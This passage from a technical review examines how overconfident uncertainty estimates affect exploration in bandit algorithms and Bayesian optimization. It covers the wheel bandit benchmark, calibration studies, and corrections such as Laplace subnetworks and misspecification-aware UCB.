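The general test for linear models works the same way. For a model with $d$ weights, the analyst takes every set of $d$ actions with independent features and solves for the weights that fit those actions exactly. Every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact solutions, whatever the mix of actions in the data. If all the exact solutions rank the truly best action first, so does every fit. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that UCB then has regret of order $\sqrt T$, as long as the problem isn't on the edge of the safe region. A rule that picks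 a random action with probability $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$ does equally well. Both results hold for the unmodified algorithms, however large the model's errors are.

The test can also show that exploration wouldn't help. In the earlier example, A and B give rewards of 0.50 and 0.60. If a model with one weight predicts $\theta$ for A and $0.9\theta$ for B, fitting A exactly gives $\theta = 0.50$ and fitting B exactly gives $\theta \approx 0.67$. Both values rank A first. No amount of data on B would change the choice, so wider error bars wouldn't help in the long run, and the model needs another feature.

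Stated uncertainty matters most between these extremes, when the ranking depends on which data the learner has. In their second theorem, Ghosh and colleagues prove that a standard UCB algorithm for linear models can have linear regret in such a setting. The model assumes that the first action has an average payoff of $\theta$ and the second $2\theta$. Suppose the actions are two paid advertisements whose true average payoffs are −0.2 and 0.3. Data on the first action alone give $\theta = -0.2$, which makes the second look even worse, at −0.4. Data on the second alone give $\theta = 0.15$, which ranks it first. The ranking is correct only if the second action makes up more than a quarter of the observations.

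Suppose a learner starts from a log of 2,500 observations of the first action, with noise of 0.5, and predicts a reward of −0.4 for the second action with a stated standard deviation of 0.02. UCB with a multiplier of 2 scores the two actions at −0.18 and −0.36, so the learner keeps playing the first and earns 0.5 less per round than it would from the second. A learner that began by trying the second action would have avoided this loss.

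Varied contexts can supply the missing data. Suppose the model's predicted advantage of A over B averages 0.05 but varies between visitors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even with no stated uncertainty, the site would show B to about 16% of visitors. Data from those visits will correct the model if it underrates B by the same amount for everyone, but may not help if it underrates B only for visitors who never see it. For contextual problems, Banerjee and Gopalan therefore require that every context keeps occurring and that the ranking of options in each one is right for any mixture of data. Riquelme and colleagues remark that some problems built from real data need little exploration.

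Too much uncertainty can be worse than too little. In an experiment with 20 actions and linear rewards, Riquelme and colleagues compared two approximations that ignore the correlations between weights. One kept the full variance of each weight, and the other used the smaller variance that each weight would have if all the others were known. The narrower version had lower regret than even the exact posterior. The wider one did badly, especially with 30 weights per action, because it kept drawing combinations of weights that the data had already made implausible. But because the rewards were linear, the experiment did not test the narrower version on a problem where the model lacks a relevant feature.

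## What bandit and optimization experiments show

Many current tests of exploration with neural networks are based on the 2018 benchmark by Riquelme and colleagues, who ran Thompson sampling with many kinds of approximate posteriors on the same bandit problems. The Bayesian last layer was among the strongest neural methods, which needs explaining because there are several known reasons to expect its error bars to be too narrow.

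### The 2018 benchmark

Every network had two hidden layers of 100 units. The learner tried each action three times, regardless of context, before it began choosing actions, and it retrained its network briefly every 20 rounds. Riquelme and colleagues reshuffled the data and repeated each run 50 times. They reported regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, so a score of 100 means the learner did no better than chance.

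Most of the problems came from ordinary datasets. In Statlog, the learner sees nine readings from a space shuttle and names one of seven states of its radiator system. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Covertype works the same way with seven types of forest, and the mushroom problem is a variant of the one Blundell and colleagues used.

The table shows regret on three of the problems, with settings that the researchers chose in advance. The bootstrapped networks form an ensemble of ten. The learner adds each new observation to each network's training set with a fixed probability, and in every round it picks one network at random and acts on its predictions.

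| Method | Mushrooms | Statlog | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 |
| Greedy network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 |
| Dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 |
| Variational inference | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 |
| Bayesian linear regression, no network | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 |

One version of the Bayesian last layer had the best average rank of any neural method across the suite, though some linear regressions without a network ranked higher. On Covertype, the greedy network did slightly better than the Bayesian last layer. Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of network training often provided enough exploration on its own, so these datasets are a weak test of how narrow error bars affect exploration.

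One paper suggests that the Bayesian last layer may have done well in its experiments because it computes its uncertainty separately, by an exact formula, but warns that this uncertainty "may be erroneous due to the simplistic model". Several rival methods have to learn predictions and uncertainty together, with little training between decisions.

To find out why variational inference scored poorly, Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, for which the best variational posterior has an exact formula. Training the posterior step by step gave worse results than using the formula, and the results improved slowly with longer training. Training time made a far larger difference than replacing the exact posterior with the formula's approximation. The method's poor scores therefore seem to come mostly from unfinished training, so they are weak evidence for the common complaint that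 variational error bars are too narrow.

### The wheel bandit

Because some of the datasets needed little exploration, Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel bandit, an artificial problem that needs a lot. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. A safe action has a mean reward of 1.2 everywhere. Each of four risky actions has a mean reward of 50 in a different quarter of the outer ring, beyond a radius $\delta$, and 1.0 everywhere else. The reward noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

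A fraction $1-\delta^2$ of contexts fall in the ring, and a given risky action pays 50 in a quarter of those. The learner has to try each of the four risky actions three times, so the chance that these 12 forced tries find at least one large reward is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\delta^2}{4}\right)^{12}.$$

The table compares this chance with the regret of three methods. The last column, calculated from the rewards, gives the regret of a learner that always takes the safe action.

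| $\delta$ | Chance that the forced tries find a 50 | Bayesian last layer | Bootstrapped networks | Greedy network | Always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 1.1 | 5.9 | 25.1 | 124 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 4.3 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 122 |
| 0.95 | 26% | 11.4 | 102.6 | 104.7 | 120 |
| 0.99 | 6% | 52.6 | 101.8 | 104.2 | 104 |

At $\delta = 0.99$ the greedy network did no better than a learner that always plays safe. Always playing safe is worse than choosing at random, because a random learner collects the large reward in a fifth of its visits to the ring.

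The Bayesian last layer avoided this partly because Riquelme and colleagues gave each action its own regression. After a risky action has been tried three times, at least 97 of its 100 feature directions still have their full prior variance. The prior mean for the noise variance was also above 1, although the wheel's true noise variance is 0.0001. Both choices kept the risky actions' error bars wide, however often the learner chose the safe action.

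On the wheel bandit, a learner can also be very overconfident and still find the large reward quickly. A risky action that has always paid 1.0 is only 0.2 behind the safe one, so with a stated standard deviation of 0.2, Thompson sampling's draw for it beats 1.2 about 16% of the time. In the quarter of the ring where that action pays 50, the prediction is off by 49, or 245 stated standard deviations. At $\delta = 0.99$, a risky action takes about 200 random tries on average to pay 50. Those tries lose around 40 in reward, less than the 48.8 lost by choosing the safe action once in the ring.

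The regression formulas also suggest why even the Bayesian last layer struggled at $\delta = 0.99$. Riquelme and colleagues gave both parameters of the noise prior the same value. Suppose that value is 6, the data determine about ten directions in the features, and a risky action has paid 1.0 on every one of $t$ tries. If the regression fits those payoffs almost perfectly, its noise variance is about $6/(5 + t/2)$, and the typical stated deviation is

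$$s \approx \sqrt{\frac{6}{5 + t/2}\cdot\frac{10}{t}} .$$

The stated deviation falls from 0.10 after 100 tries to 0.036 after 300, nearly as fast as $1/t$, because the noise estimate also shrinks. The gap of 0.2 is then more than five deviations, and the learner almost stops trying the action. The chance that 300 random tries have all missed the large reward is 0.06% at $\delta = 0.95$ and 22% at $\delta = 0.99$. Until the first large reward arrives, the error in the ring stays at 49 while the stated deviation keeps falling.

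The final regrets are consistent with this rough calculation. Over the last 500 rounds, the Bayesian last layer's regret was 5% of the regret from choosing at random when $\delta = 0.95$ and 46% when $\delta = 0.99$, so many runs at $\delta = 0.99$ had probably stopped exploring too soon.

The network's features seem to have contributed little. A Bayesian linear regression on the two raw coordinates scored 10.7 and 57.9 at the two highest values of $\delta$, about the same as the Bayesian last layer, although the wheel's rewards are far from linear. At $\delta = 0.99$, a sampling method that adds noise to each training step scored 45.6 and one of the simpler linear regressions scored 37.8. Both did better than the Bayesian last layer, which Riquelme and colleagues call "probably the best algorithm" on the wheel.

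The results also depended on tuning. Tuning the Bayesian last layer on Statlog cut its regret there from 0.9 to 0.5 but raised its regret on the wheel at $\delta = 0.95$ from 11.4 to 36.0. The same action is right about 80% of the time in Statlog, so tuning on Statlog may favor settings that explore too little for the wheel.

In 2026 Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used the same benchmark, keeping the wheel, the two layers of 100 units and the three forced tries. Their network takes the action as an input, however, so all five actions share one posterior, and observations of the safe action can narrow the error bars on the risky ones.

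### Why the bootstrapped networks got stuck

An ensemble of ten networks did barely better than one greedy network on the harder wheels. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the large reward was so rare that the networks mostly agreed, and the learner kept choosing the safe action.

Bootstrapping only reweights outcomes that the learner has already seen. At $\delta = 0.99$, all the forced tries return rewards of about 1.0 in 94% of runs, so in those runs every network's training set contains only such rewards for the risky actions. With noise of 0.01, it hardly matters which of these rewards a network received. A Bayesian prior, by contrast, can assign probability to rewards the learner has never observed.

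The networks also start from different random weights, but this may not make their predictions differ much. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019) point out in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* that several networks can settle on different weights that compute the same function, and together they then predict no better than one network.

Even when exploration finds a rare high reward, it may have little effect on the network at first. In a typical setup, the networks trained every 20 rounds on 20 batches of 512 observations. After 10,000 rounds, a single reward of 50 would appear about once in each training session, among roughly 10,000 ordinary rewards. A Bayesian linear regression, by contrast, fully accounts for it immediately.

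Adding networks didn't help. When Riquelme and colleagues tuned the size of the ensemble, they ended up with two or three networks instead of ten. The version tuned on the mushroom problem scored 62.8 and 87.3 on the two hardest wheels, better than the ensemble of ten but far behind the Bayesian last layer at $\delta = 0.95$.

Encouraging more exploration can also hurt performance. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, Anand and Liaw (2025) tested Zhang's method of giving extra weight to models that predict high rewards. Across eleven benchmarks, including the wheel, it generally beat ordinary Thompson sampling when the model was linear or logistic. With neural networks it tended to do worse, and in several cases performance deteriorated very quickly. Increasing the extra weight helped when the posterior samples were accurate and hurt when they were noisy.

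### Searching for the best input

Bayesian optimization is the search for the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as a material's strength as a function of how a factory makes it. A model called the surrogate predicts the function from the evaluations so far. An acquisition function then combines the prediction $\mu(x)$ and the stated deviation $s(x)$ to choose the next input. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new evaluation would beat the best value so far, $f^+$:

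$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu(x) - f^+)\,\Phi(Z) + s(x)\,\varphi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^+}{s(x)},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best value so far is 0.50 and the model predicts 0.45 for an untried input. The expected improvement is 0.020 if the stated deviation is 0.10, but only about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ if it is 0.01.

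An overconfident optimizer can neglect a promising region, but it is less likely than a bandit algorithm to get stuck on a single choice. A bandit algorithm that recommends articles on a website earns clicks each time it repeats the article it rates highest. An optimizer gains nothing by repeating its best input, and if evaluations are noiseless, the expected improvement at that input is zero. It therefore keeps trying new inputs, though perhaps in the wrong region.

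*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared Gaussian processes with several kinds of neural surrogate. Its ensembles had five networks, each trained on a random 80% of the evaluations. On the standard test functions, ensembles did consistently worse than the other surrogates, and on some they levelled off at clearly lower values. Changing the number of networks made little difference.

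Li, Rudner and Wilson varied the amount of training data and found that fewer evaluations could "paradoxically" make an ensemble less uncertain. Networks trained separately on little data ended up with more similar weights, and the loss stayed fairly flat along the straight line between two of them, whereas more data led to more distinct solutions. Standard problems in Bayesian optimization rarely involve more than about 600 evaluations, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. When the researchers allowed many more evaluations, the ensembles improved greatly.

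Fellaji and Pennerath similarly found that disagreement among an ensemble's members rose with training data up to about 1,000 images. In both cases, the ensemble was overconfident when it had been trained on almost no data. This is a serious fault in an optimizer, but it is the opposite of overconfidence that grows with data.

Li, Rudner and Wilson also tested the quality of predictions and uncertainty separately, by building hybrid surrogates that took the prediction $\mu(x)$ from one model and the uncertainty $s(x)$ from another. In high-dimensional problems, predictions from a network with carefully sampled weights worked best with a Gaussian process's uncertainty, which suggests that the network predicted better but estimated its own errors less well. In low-dimensional problems, using the Gaussian process's uncertainty helped the network little. On a problem with 6,320 dimensions, an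 infinitely wide network beat the Gaussian process on both prediction and uncertainty.

The paper is less clear about deep kernel learning. It describes the method as relatively competitive and says this suggests that the layers below the last may not need a posterior, but it ranks the method among the weaker ones across all the experiments.

### Does better calibration lower regret?

Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, tested directly whether calibration matters. They ran 1,000 optimizations with each surrogate, covering 100 test functions with one to ten inputs. Each run started with 10 random evaluations, and the optimizer then chose 90 more. They measured calibration error as the average squared difference between a stated percentile and the share of outcomes that fall below it.

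They also trained each surrogate on 100 random evaluations, which shows how much the optimizer's choice of data affects calibration:

| Surrogate | Calibration error, random data | Calibration error, data chosen by the optimizer | Final regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.0013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.0022 |
| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.0316 |
| Variational network | 0.089 | 0.119 | 0.5614 |

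The deep ensemble's typical gap between stated and actual percentages (the square root of the calibration error) grew from about 6 points to about 15. Both columns used the same amount of data, so the increase comes from how the data was collected. Some of the increase may be harmless, because the test points covered the whole range of inputs while the optimizer concentrated on regions where good values seemed likely.

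The best-calibrated surrogates also had the lowest regret, but this pattern held mostly between types of model. Within a single type, better-calibrated runs generally did not have lower regret, and among variational networks, the worse-calibrated runs had lower regret.

The most informative experiment multiplied every predicted standard deviation by a constant between 0.01 and 100 throughout a run. All the surrogates were best calibrated when the constant was above 1, so their original predictions were somewhat overconfident. But the Gaussian processes and deep ensembles had their lowest regret with the original standard deviations. Moderate rescaling did little harm, and regret rose quickly only when the calibration error exceeded about 0.08. At the same calibration error, models with narrower error bars tended to have lower regret.

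The formula for expected improvement helps explain this. When $s(x)$ is very large compared with the differences between predictions, expected improvement is about $0.4\,s(x)$, so the optimizer chooses points by their uncertainty alone. Foldager and colleagues compare this to random search. When the error bars are too narrow, the optimizer at least still uses the model's predictions.

The rescaling experiment, however, used a constant multiplier over 90 choices, so it tested only a fixed amount of overconfidence and not overconfidence that keeps growing. For simple bandits, Huang and colleagues proved that a suitable rule can tolerate a fixed amount, but they gave no such guarantee for growing overconfidence. Foldager and colleagues also measured calibration on noisy outcomes, and noise can hide narrow epistemic error bars.

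Correcting the error bars during the search generally didn't lower regret either. Recalibration reduced the deep ensemble's calibration error from 0.024 to 0.017, but its final regret rose slightly. Foldager and colleagues attribute this to the small samples. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the measured share of outcomes below its predicted 90th percentile has a standard deviation of 9.5 points with 10 observations and 3 points with 100, so a correction can easily move the error bars in the wrong direction. In an experiment that tuned the settings of a digit classifier, recalibration doubled the Gaussian process's calibration error on separate test data.

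In some bandit experiments, better calibration did accompany lower regret. Bui, Mallada and Liu (2024), in *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, applied UCB to last-layer features and weighted each observation according to an upper bound on its reward's noise variance. For rewards between 0 and 1 with a predicted mean of $\mu$, that bound is $\mu(1-\mu)$. They report better calibration and lower regret than other neural UCB methods on synthetic data and several standard datasets, and cite earlier work in which recalibrating a neural UCB algorithm also lowered regret.

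Better calibration can also make error bars narrower. At a click rate of 0.05, the bound on the noise variance is 0.0475, so each observation gets about 21 times the weight it would with a noise variance of 1. With the same multiplier and a wide prior, this makes the error bars about 4.6 times narrower. The weighting also changes the predictions, so the lower regret can't be attributed to calibration alone.

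### Uncertainty and error over time

To show that overconfidence grows with data, an experiment has to compare predicted uncertainty with error at several sample sizes. The published experiments on the wheel bandit vary how rare the large reward is and show that some learners explore too little, but they don't track a learner's error bars from round to round. Foldager and colleagues compared calibration only at 100 evaluations. Li, Rudner and Wilson varied the amount of data and examined the ensembles' uncertainty, but didn't report its ratio to the error.

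*MASPOB* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked uncertainty over time in a different kind of search. Its system chooses prompts for a team of language-model agents, with 20 options per agent. Each evaluation runs the whole team on a set of test questions, so the search is limited to 50 evaluations, the first five of them random. A neural network predicts how well each combination of prompts will score, and a UCB bonus favors combinations unlike those already tried.

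Hong and colleagues compared two ways of computing the bonus. One applied the linear regression formula to fixed numerical descriptions of the prompts, and the other used the neural network's uncertainty. The linear uncertainty fell by 72% over 45 rounds, compared with only 22% for the neural uncertainty. Switching to the neural version lowered the team's accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points across three benchmarks.

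This is the opposite of a neural network becoming certain too quickly. If uncertainty falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, going from 5 to 50 evaluations reduces it by 68%, close to the linear result. The match may be partly coincidence, because each prompt's description has 1,024 numbers, far more than 50 evaluations can determine. But the prompts for each agent were paraphrases of one another, so their descriptions probably differed in only a few directions.

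Hong and colleagues argue that neural uncertainty converges too slowly for a search of only 50 evaluations. This is plausible, but they plotted the uncertainty without the prediction error. If the network's errors also fell by about 22%, the slower decline in its uncertainty was correct and the linear version became overconfident. The lower accuracy doesn't show that the network's uncertainty was too high, since even a well-calibrated bonus can explore too much in so short a search.

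They also varied the UCB multiplier for the linear version, which affects the choices in the same way as widening or narrowing all the error bars. Average accuracy on two benchmarks was 69.7% with their usual multiplier of 0.2, 67.6% with 0.05, and 68.9% with 1. In this search, making the multiplier four times smaller did more harm than making it five times larger, whereas Foldager and colleagues found it safer for error bars to be too narrow than too wide.

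*Selecting Critical Scenarios of DER Adoption in Distribution Grids Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) used Gaussian processes to search for the patterns of adoption of small energy sources that would put the most stress on a power grid. It plotted predictions, with error bars of two standard deviations, against true values at the start of the search and again after 333 evaluations. Both the errors and the error bars had shrunk. Two snapshots don't establish which shrank faster, and a Gaussian process doesn't have a neural network's problems with learned features.

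None of the neural-network experiments described here reports the ratio of error to estimated uncertainty as a search proceeds. The wheel bandit would be convenient for measuring it, because the true average rewards are known everywhere. An experimenter could record each action's error and estimated standard deviation every 1,000 rounds, inside and outside the ring, and repeat the test with separate regressions and one shared model.

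## Corrections, and which failure each one repairs

A model's error bars can be too narrow because it ignores uncertainty about its features, has too few features, or can't fit the truth with any setting of its weights. Researchers have proposed corrections for all three problems. Many corrections widen the error bars when data is scarce, but the added width disappears as data accumulates, so overconfidence still grows.

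### Adding the earlier layers' uncertainty

The uncertainty that a Bayesian last layer leaves out comes from the weights below it. An engineer could recover much of it by using the derivatives of the network's output with respect to those weights as extra features, but a large network has millions of them. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues therefore approximate the derivatives by $A\phi(x)$, a linear function of the last-layer features, and fit the matrix $A$ by least squares on the training inputs. The variance becomes

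$$s(x)^2 = \phi(x)^\top \left(\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(I + A^\top A)^{-1}}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1} \phi(x).$$

Compared with the ordinary formula, only the prior has changed. Its covariance is now $\tau^2(I + A^\top A)$ instead of $\tau^2 I$, which is at least as wide in every direction. But the data term is the same, and it eventually outweighs any prior. Suppose the correction makes the prior variance ten times larger in one direction, with noise of 0.5 and an original prior deviation of 1:

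| Observations in that direction | Ordinary stated deviation | Corrected stated deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.494 |
| 100 | 0.0499 | 0.0500 |

On inputs like the training data, the average variance still can't exceed $\sigma^2F/N$. If the last layer's error bars are five times too narrow there because the data determine 25 times as many directions in the whole network as in the last layer, they stay about five times too narrow. The correction doesn't repair feature collapse either, because the variance still depends on $x$ only through $\phi(x)$. If the network maps a 10,000-word article to the same features as short articles, it gets the same error bar as they do.

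The calculation takes about as much compute as an ordinary last layer, and less if it uses a random subset of the observations. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.046 to 0.029.

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, changed the training objective instead. They train the features together with a normal posterior over the last-layer weights, with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, by maximising

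$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log \mathcal{N}\bigl(y_i;\, \phi_i^\top m,\, \sigma^2\bigr) - \frac{\phi_i^\top S\,\phi_i}{2\sigma^2}\right] - \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior},\, \text{prior}).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, the second penalises features about which the posterior is uncertain, and the third keeps the posterior close to the prior. The network can train on small random batches, and the computation for the last layer grows only with the square of its width. Training this way also avoids optimising the exact marginal likelihood, which can reward a network for collapsing its features.

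For fixed features and noise, setting the derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives exactly the covariance of an ordinary Bayesian last layer. Any improvement must therefore come from better features, a different noise estimate or incomplete training of $S$. The default method still treats the features as certain. Harrison and colleagues tried a version with uncertain features, but for their standard classifier on CIFAR-10 it raised the ECE from 0.022 to 0.058.

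Both methods more than halved regret on the harder wheel bandits, the artificial problems with a rare large reward. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from random choice:

| Method | $\delta = 0.95$ | $\delta = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Last layer with the wider prior | 4.7 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary last layer, Harrison and colleagues | 11.4 | 52.6 |
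| Variational last layer | 4.8 | 24.4 |

The comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary last layer would do with a larger $\tau$, which is the obvious alternative to the first correction. At $\delta = 0.95$, much of the variational method's gain came from finding the large rewards sooner. Over the last 500 rounds, its regret was 4.2, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary last layer.

### Choosing which weights to treat as uncertain

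A last layer is one subset of a network's weights, and there is no reason why it should be the best one. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, consider any subset $S$ of $k$ weights and treat the others as known. If $g_S(x)$ holds the output's derivatives with respect to the chosen weights and $\Omega_{S,S}$ is the matching block of the full precision matrix, the variance is

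$$s_S(x)^2 = g_S(x)^\top\, \Omega_{S,S}^{-1}\, g_S(x).$$

They prove that the variance from a subset of the weights, averaged over inputs like the training data, is never larger than the variance from all the weights, and that adding weights to the subset never lowers it.

If the derivatives are uncorrelated, the average variance is $\sigma^2/N$ times the effective dimension of the chosen weights, and the weights with the largest derivatives on the data add most to it. The first algorithm, Gradient-Laplace, therefore keeps the $k$ weights with the largest average squared derivatives. The second, Greedy-Laplace, starts with $2k$ candidates and chooses from them one at a time, giving less credit to candidates that overlap with weights already chosen. Building the matrix takes on the order of $Nk^2$ operations, and the greedy version takes on the order of $k^3$ more.

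This selection suits familiar inputs better than untried actions. A weight with a zero derivative on every past input gets the lowest possible score, even though it may be the weight needed to give an untried action a wide error bar. Engineers could include untried actions in the scoring data, since scoring doesn't require outcomes.

Raha and colleagues tested the algorithms for 16,000 rounds on a wheel with $\delta = 0.95$, using a network of 11,001 weights:

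| Weights treated as uncertain | Total regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 30,266 | 6,573 |
| 100, Gradient-Laplace | 38,177 | 6,905 |
| 100, Greedy-Laplace | 21,569 | 5,895 |
| 500, Gradient-Laplace | 8,212 | 355 |
| 500, Greedy-Laplace | 8,617 | 575 |

With 100 weights, about as many as the last layer has, neither algorithm was clearly better than the last-layer method. With 500, both were much better and far more consistent. The last-layer method's standard error over 25 runs implies a standard deviation of about 33,000. Runs would vary by roughly that much if a third of them never found a large reward, losing about 76,000 each, while the others did as well as Gradient-Laplace. The larger subset seems to help mainly by preventing runs from getting stuck.

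Random choice would lose about 61,000 on this wheel. The best score is 13% of that, and the last layer's is 49%. The original Bayesian last layer of Riquelme and colleagues, which used a separate regression for each action, scored 11.4% at the same $\delta$. The setups differ too much to rank these results directly. In particular, the safe action here gives a reward of 1.0 instead of 1.2, the same as a risky action outside its rewarding region, so exploring loses no reward in most of the disc. Still, separate regressions may matter as much as the choice of weights.

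### Adding infinitely many features

Many networks build their outputs from ramp functions such as $\max(0, x-c)$, which are flat up to a point $c$ and then rise in a straight line. A network with finitely many ramps has no more bends far from the data, so its output and its stated standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. A classifier's confidence therefore levels off instead of falling to chance level.

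Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add the uncertainty of infinitely many further ramps, with starting points spread along the whole line in both directions. With one input variable centred on the data, this gives

$$s_{\text{new}}(x)^2 = s(x)^2 + \frac{v\,|x|^3}{3},$$

where $v$ sets the scale. With several input variables, the added terms are averaged. The prediction itself hardly changes.

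Suppose a two-class network's score at distance $x$ is $2x$, with an estimated standard deviation of $x$. Its confidence is about 96% at distances of 10, 100 and 1,000. With $v = 1$, the extra variance lowers these confidences to 82%, 63% and 54%, approaching the 50% of a random guess.

The added term contains no $N$, so more observations near the centre don't shrink it. It widens the error bars that variance starvation makes too narrow far outside the data. But the term is almost zero near the centre, so it adds little in a gap between two clusters of observations there. It also does little when the model lacks a feature it needs within the data's range, as with the straight line fitted to a curve.

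To improve the error bars closer to the data, Kristiadi and colleagues apply the same formula to the outputs of each hidden layer. In tests on unfamiliar images, they set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar ones it accepted. That share fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for networks trained on handwritten digits, and from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10. The method needs no retraining and only one extra pass through the network per prediction. However, these are classification results, and an untried action may lie near the centre of the data. For example, an article of average length on a common topic may get almost no extra uncertainty even if nobody has ever seen it.

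### Keeping uncertainty through retraining

When a website retrains its network, its old precision matrix no longer applies, because it describes the old features. With a complete log, the site can pass every past input through the new network and recompute the matrix. *Neural Linear Bandits* (Zahavy and Mannor, 2019) studied a learner that stores only 100 observations per action. After each retraining, the learner lost its record of how often it had tried poor actions and explored them again, so its regret jumped every 400 rounds.

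Their remedy, likelihood matching, looks for a new covariance matrix $P$ that reproduces the old variances $s_j^2$ at the stored inputs:

$$\min_{P \succeq 0}\; \sum_{j} \bigl(\phi_j^\top P\, \phi_j - s_j^2\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\phi_j$ holds the new features of stored input $j$, and $P \succeq 0$ means no variance can be negative. With 50 features, solving this took 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop for each action and each retraining, which would be impractical for thousands of articles.

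The method prevents error bars from becoming too wide. If the old error bars were too narrow, it carries that error over to the new features. It also leaves most of the matrix undetermined, since 100 stored inputs give only 100 equations for 1,275 separate entries.

On the space-shuttle data, the average reward over 5,000 rounds was 4,825 with matching, 4,681 when the learner carried over only its predictions, and 4,623 when it carried over nothing. On a smartphone data set, however, matching scored 2,660, compared with 3,065 for carrying over only the predictions.

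*Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) avoids periodic retraining by updating all the weights after each observation. Its stated variance has a part for the last layer and a part for the hidden layers:

$$s(x)^2 = L\,\Sigma_{\text{last}}\,L^\top + H\,\Sigma_{\text{hidden}}\,H^\top,$$

where $L$ and $H$ hold the output's derivatives with respect to the two groups of weights. The method stores the full covariance of the last layer but only a compressed version for the hidden layers, so the cost of an update grows in proportion to the number of hidden weights. Compression and the missing correlations between the two groups both introduce errors. To justify predictions from these incomplete covariances, the paper uses the idea of a martingale posterior, which specifies a distribution for the next outcome directly instead of deriving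 it from a prior and a likelihood.

On data from a video recommendation service, the method had the highest average daily reward and the second-lowest running time of those tested. In Bayesian optimization, a variational last layer found better values but took longer.

The update rule also allows the weights to drift over time. In a standard filter of this kind, the variance of an unobserved weight grows a little each round, which would eventually lead the learner back to a neglected action. The faster version omits this growth when it carries the last layer's covariance forward, so that layer's uncertainty about a neglected action doesn't grow back.

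Its version of Thompson sampling does explore in another way, by drawing a possible outcome for each action, including the noise, instead of a possible average reward. If articles A and B had known click rates of 0.50 and 0.45 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner would show B in 47% of rounds, however much data it had. This keeps it from getting stuck but would lose about 24,000 clicks per million rounds.

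### Allowing for a wrong model

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that some function in the model's class is within $\epsilon$ of the truth at every input. Their modified UCB rule chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \left(\beta_t + \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\right) s(x),$$

where $\beta_t$ is the usual multiplier in round $t$ and $\sigma$ is the assumed noise. Each of the $t$ past observations may be off by as much as $\epsilon$, and the new term bounds how far all these errors together could shift the prediction. Because it grows as $\sqrt t$, it cancels the usual $1/\sqrt t$ decline in stated uncertainty.

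For the straight line fitted to $x + 0.3x^2$, the smallest possible $\epsilon$ is 0.15. At $x=1$, where the stated deviation is $1/\sqrt N$ and the noise is 0.5, the added width is

$$\frac{0.15\sqrt N}{0.5}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N} = 0.30 .$$

It is the same at 100 observations as at a million, and wide enough to include the lasting error of 0.2.

If the added width never goes away, the two-article site keeps losing clicks. Suppose it keeps a separate estimate for each article, and B is worse, with a click rate of 0.45 against A's 0.50. An article shown in a fraction $q$ of rounds has a stated deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{qt}$, so its added bonus is $\epsilon/\sqrt q$, which depends on how often the site shows the article, not on how long the site has been running. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the two scores balance when B gets about 2.8% of rounds. The site would then keep collecting the data needed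 to notice a rise in B's click rate, but it loses about 1,400 clicks per million rounds for as long as the rates stay the same. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, B's share would be 22% and the loss about 11,000.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Bogunovic and Krause show that when the model may be wrong by $\epsilon$, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\epsilon T$ over $T$ rounds. The regret they guarantee for a linear model with $F$ features is higher by a factor of about $\sqrt F$.

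The rule also requires knowing $\epsilon$. A second algorithm avoids this by working in phases, each twice as long as the last. During a phase, it always tries the action with the largest estimated uncertainty, whatever its predicted reward. It then discards actions whose upper bounds fall below the highest lower bound and starts the next phase with a fresh model. It may discard the best action, but the proof shows that a nearly as good one remains. This works only when the same actions are available every round. For changing contexts, another method runs several copies of the UCB rule with different guesses for $\epsilon$ and drops those that perform worse than their guarantees allow.

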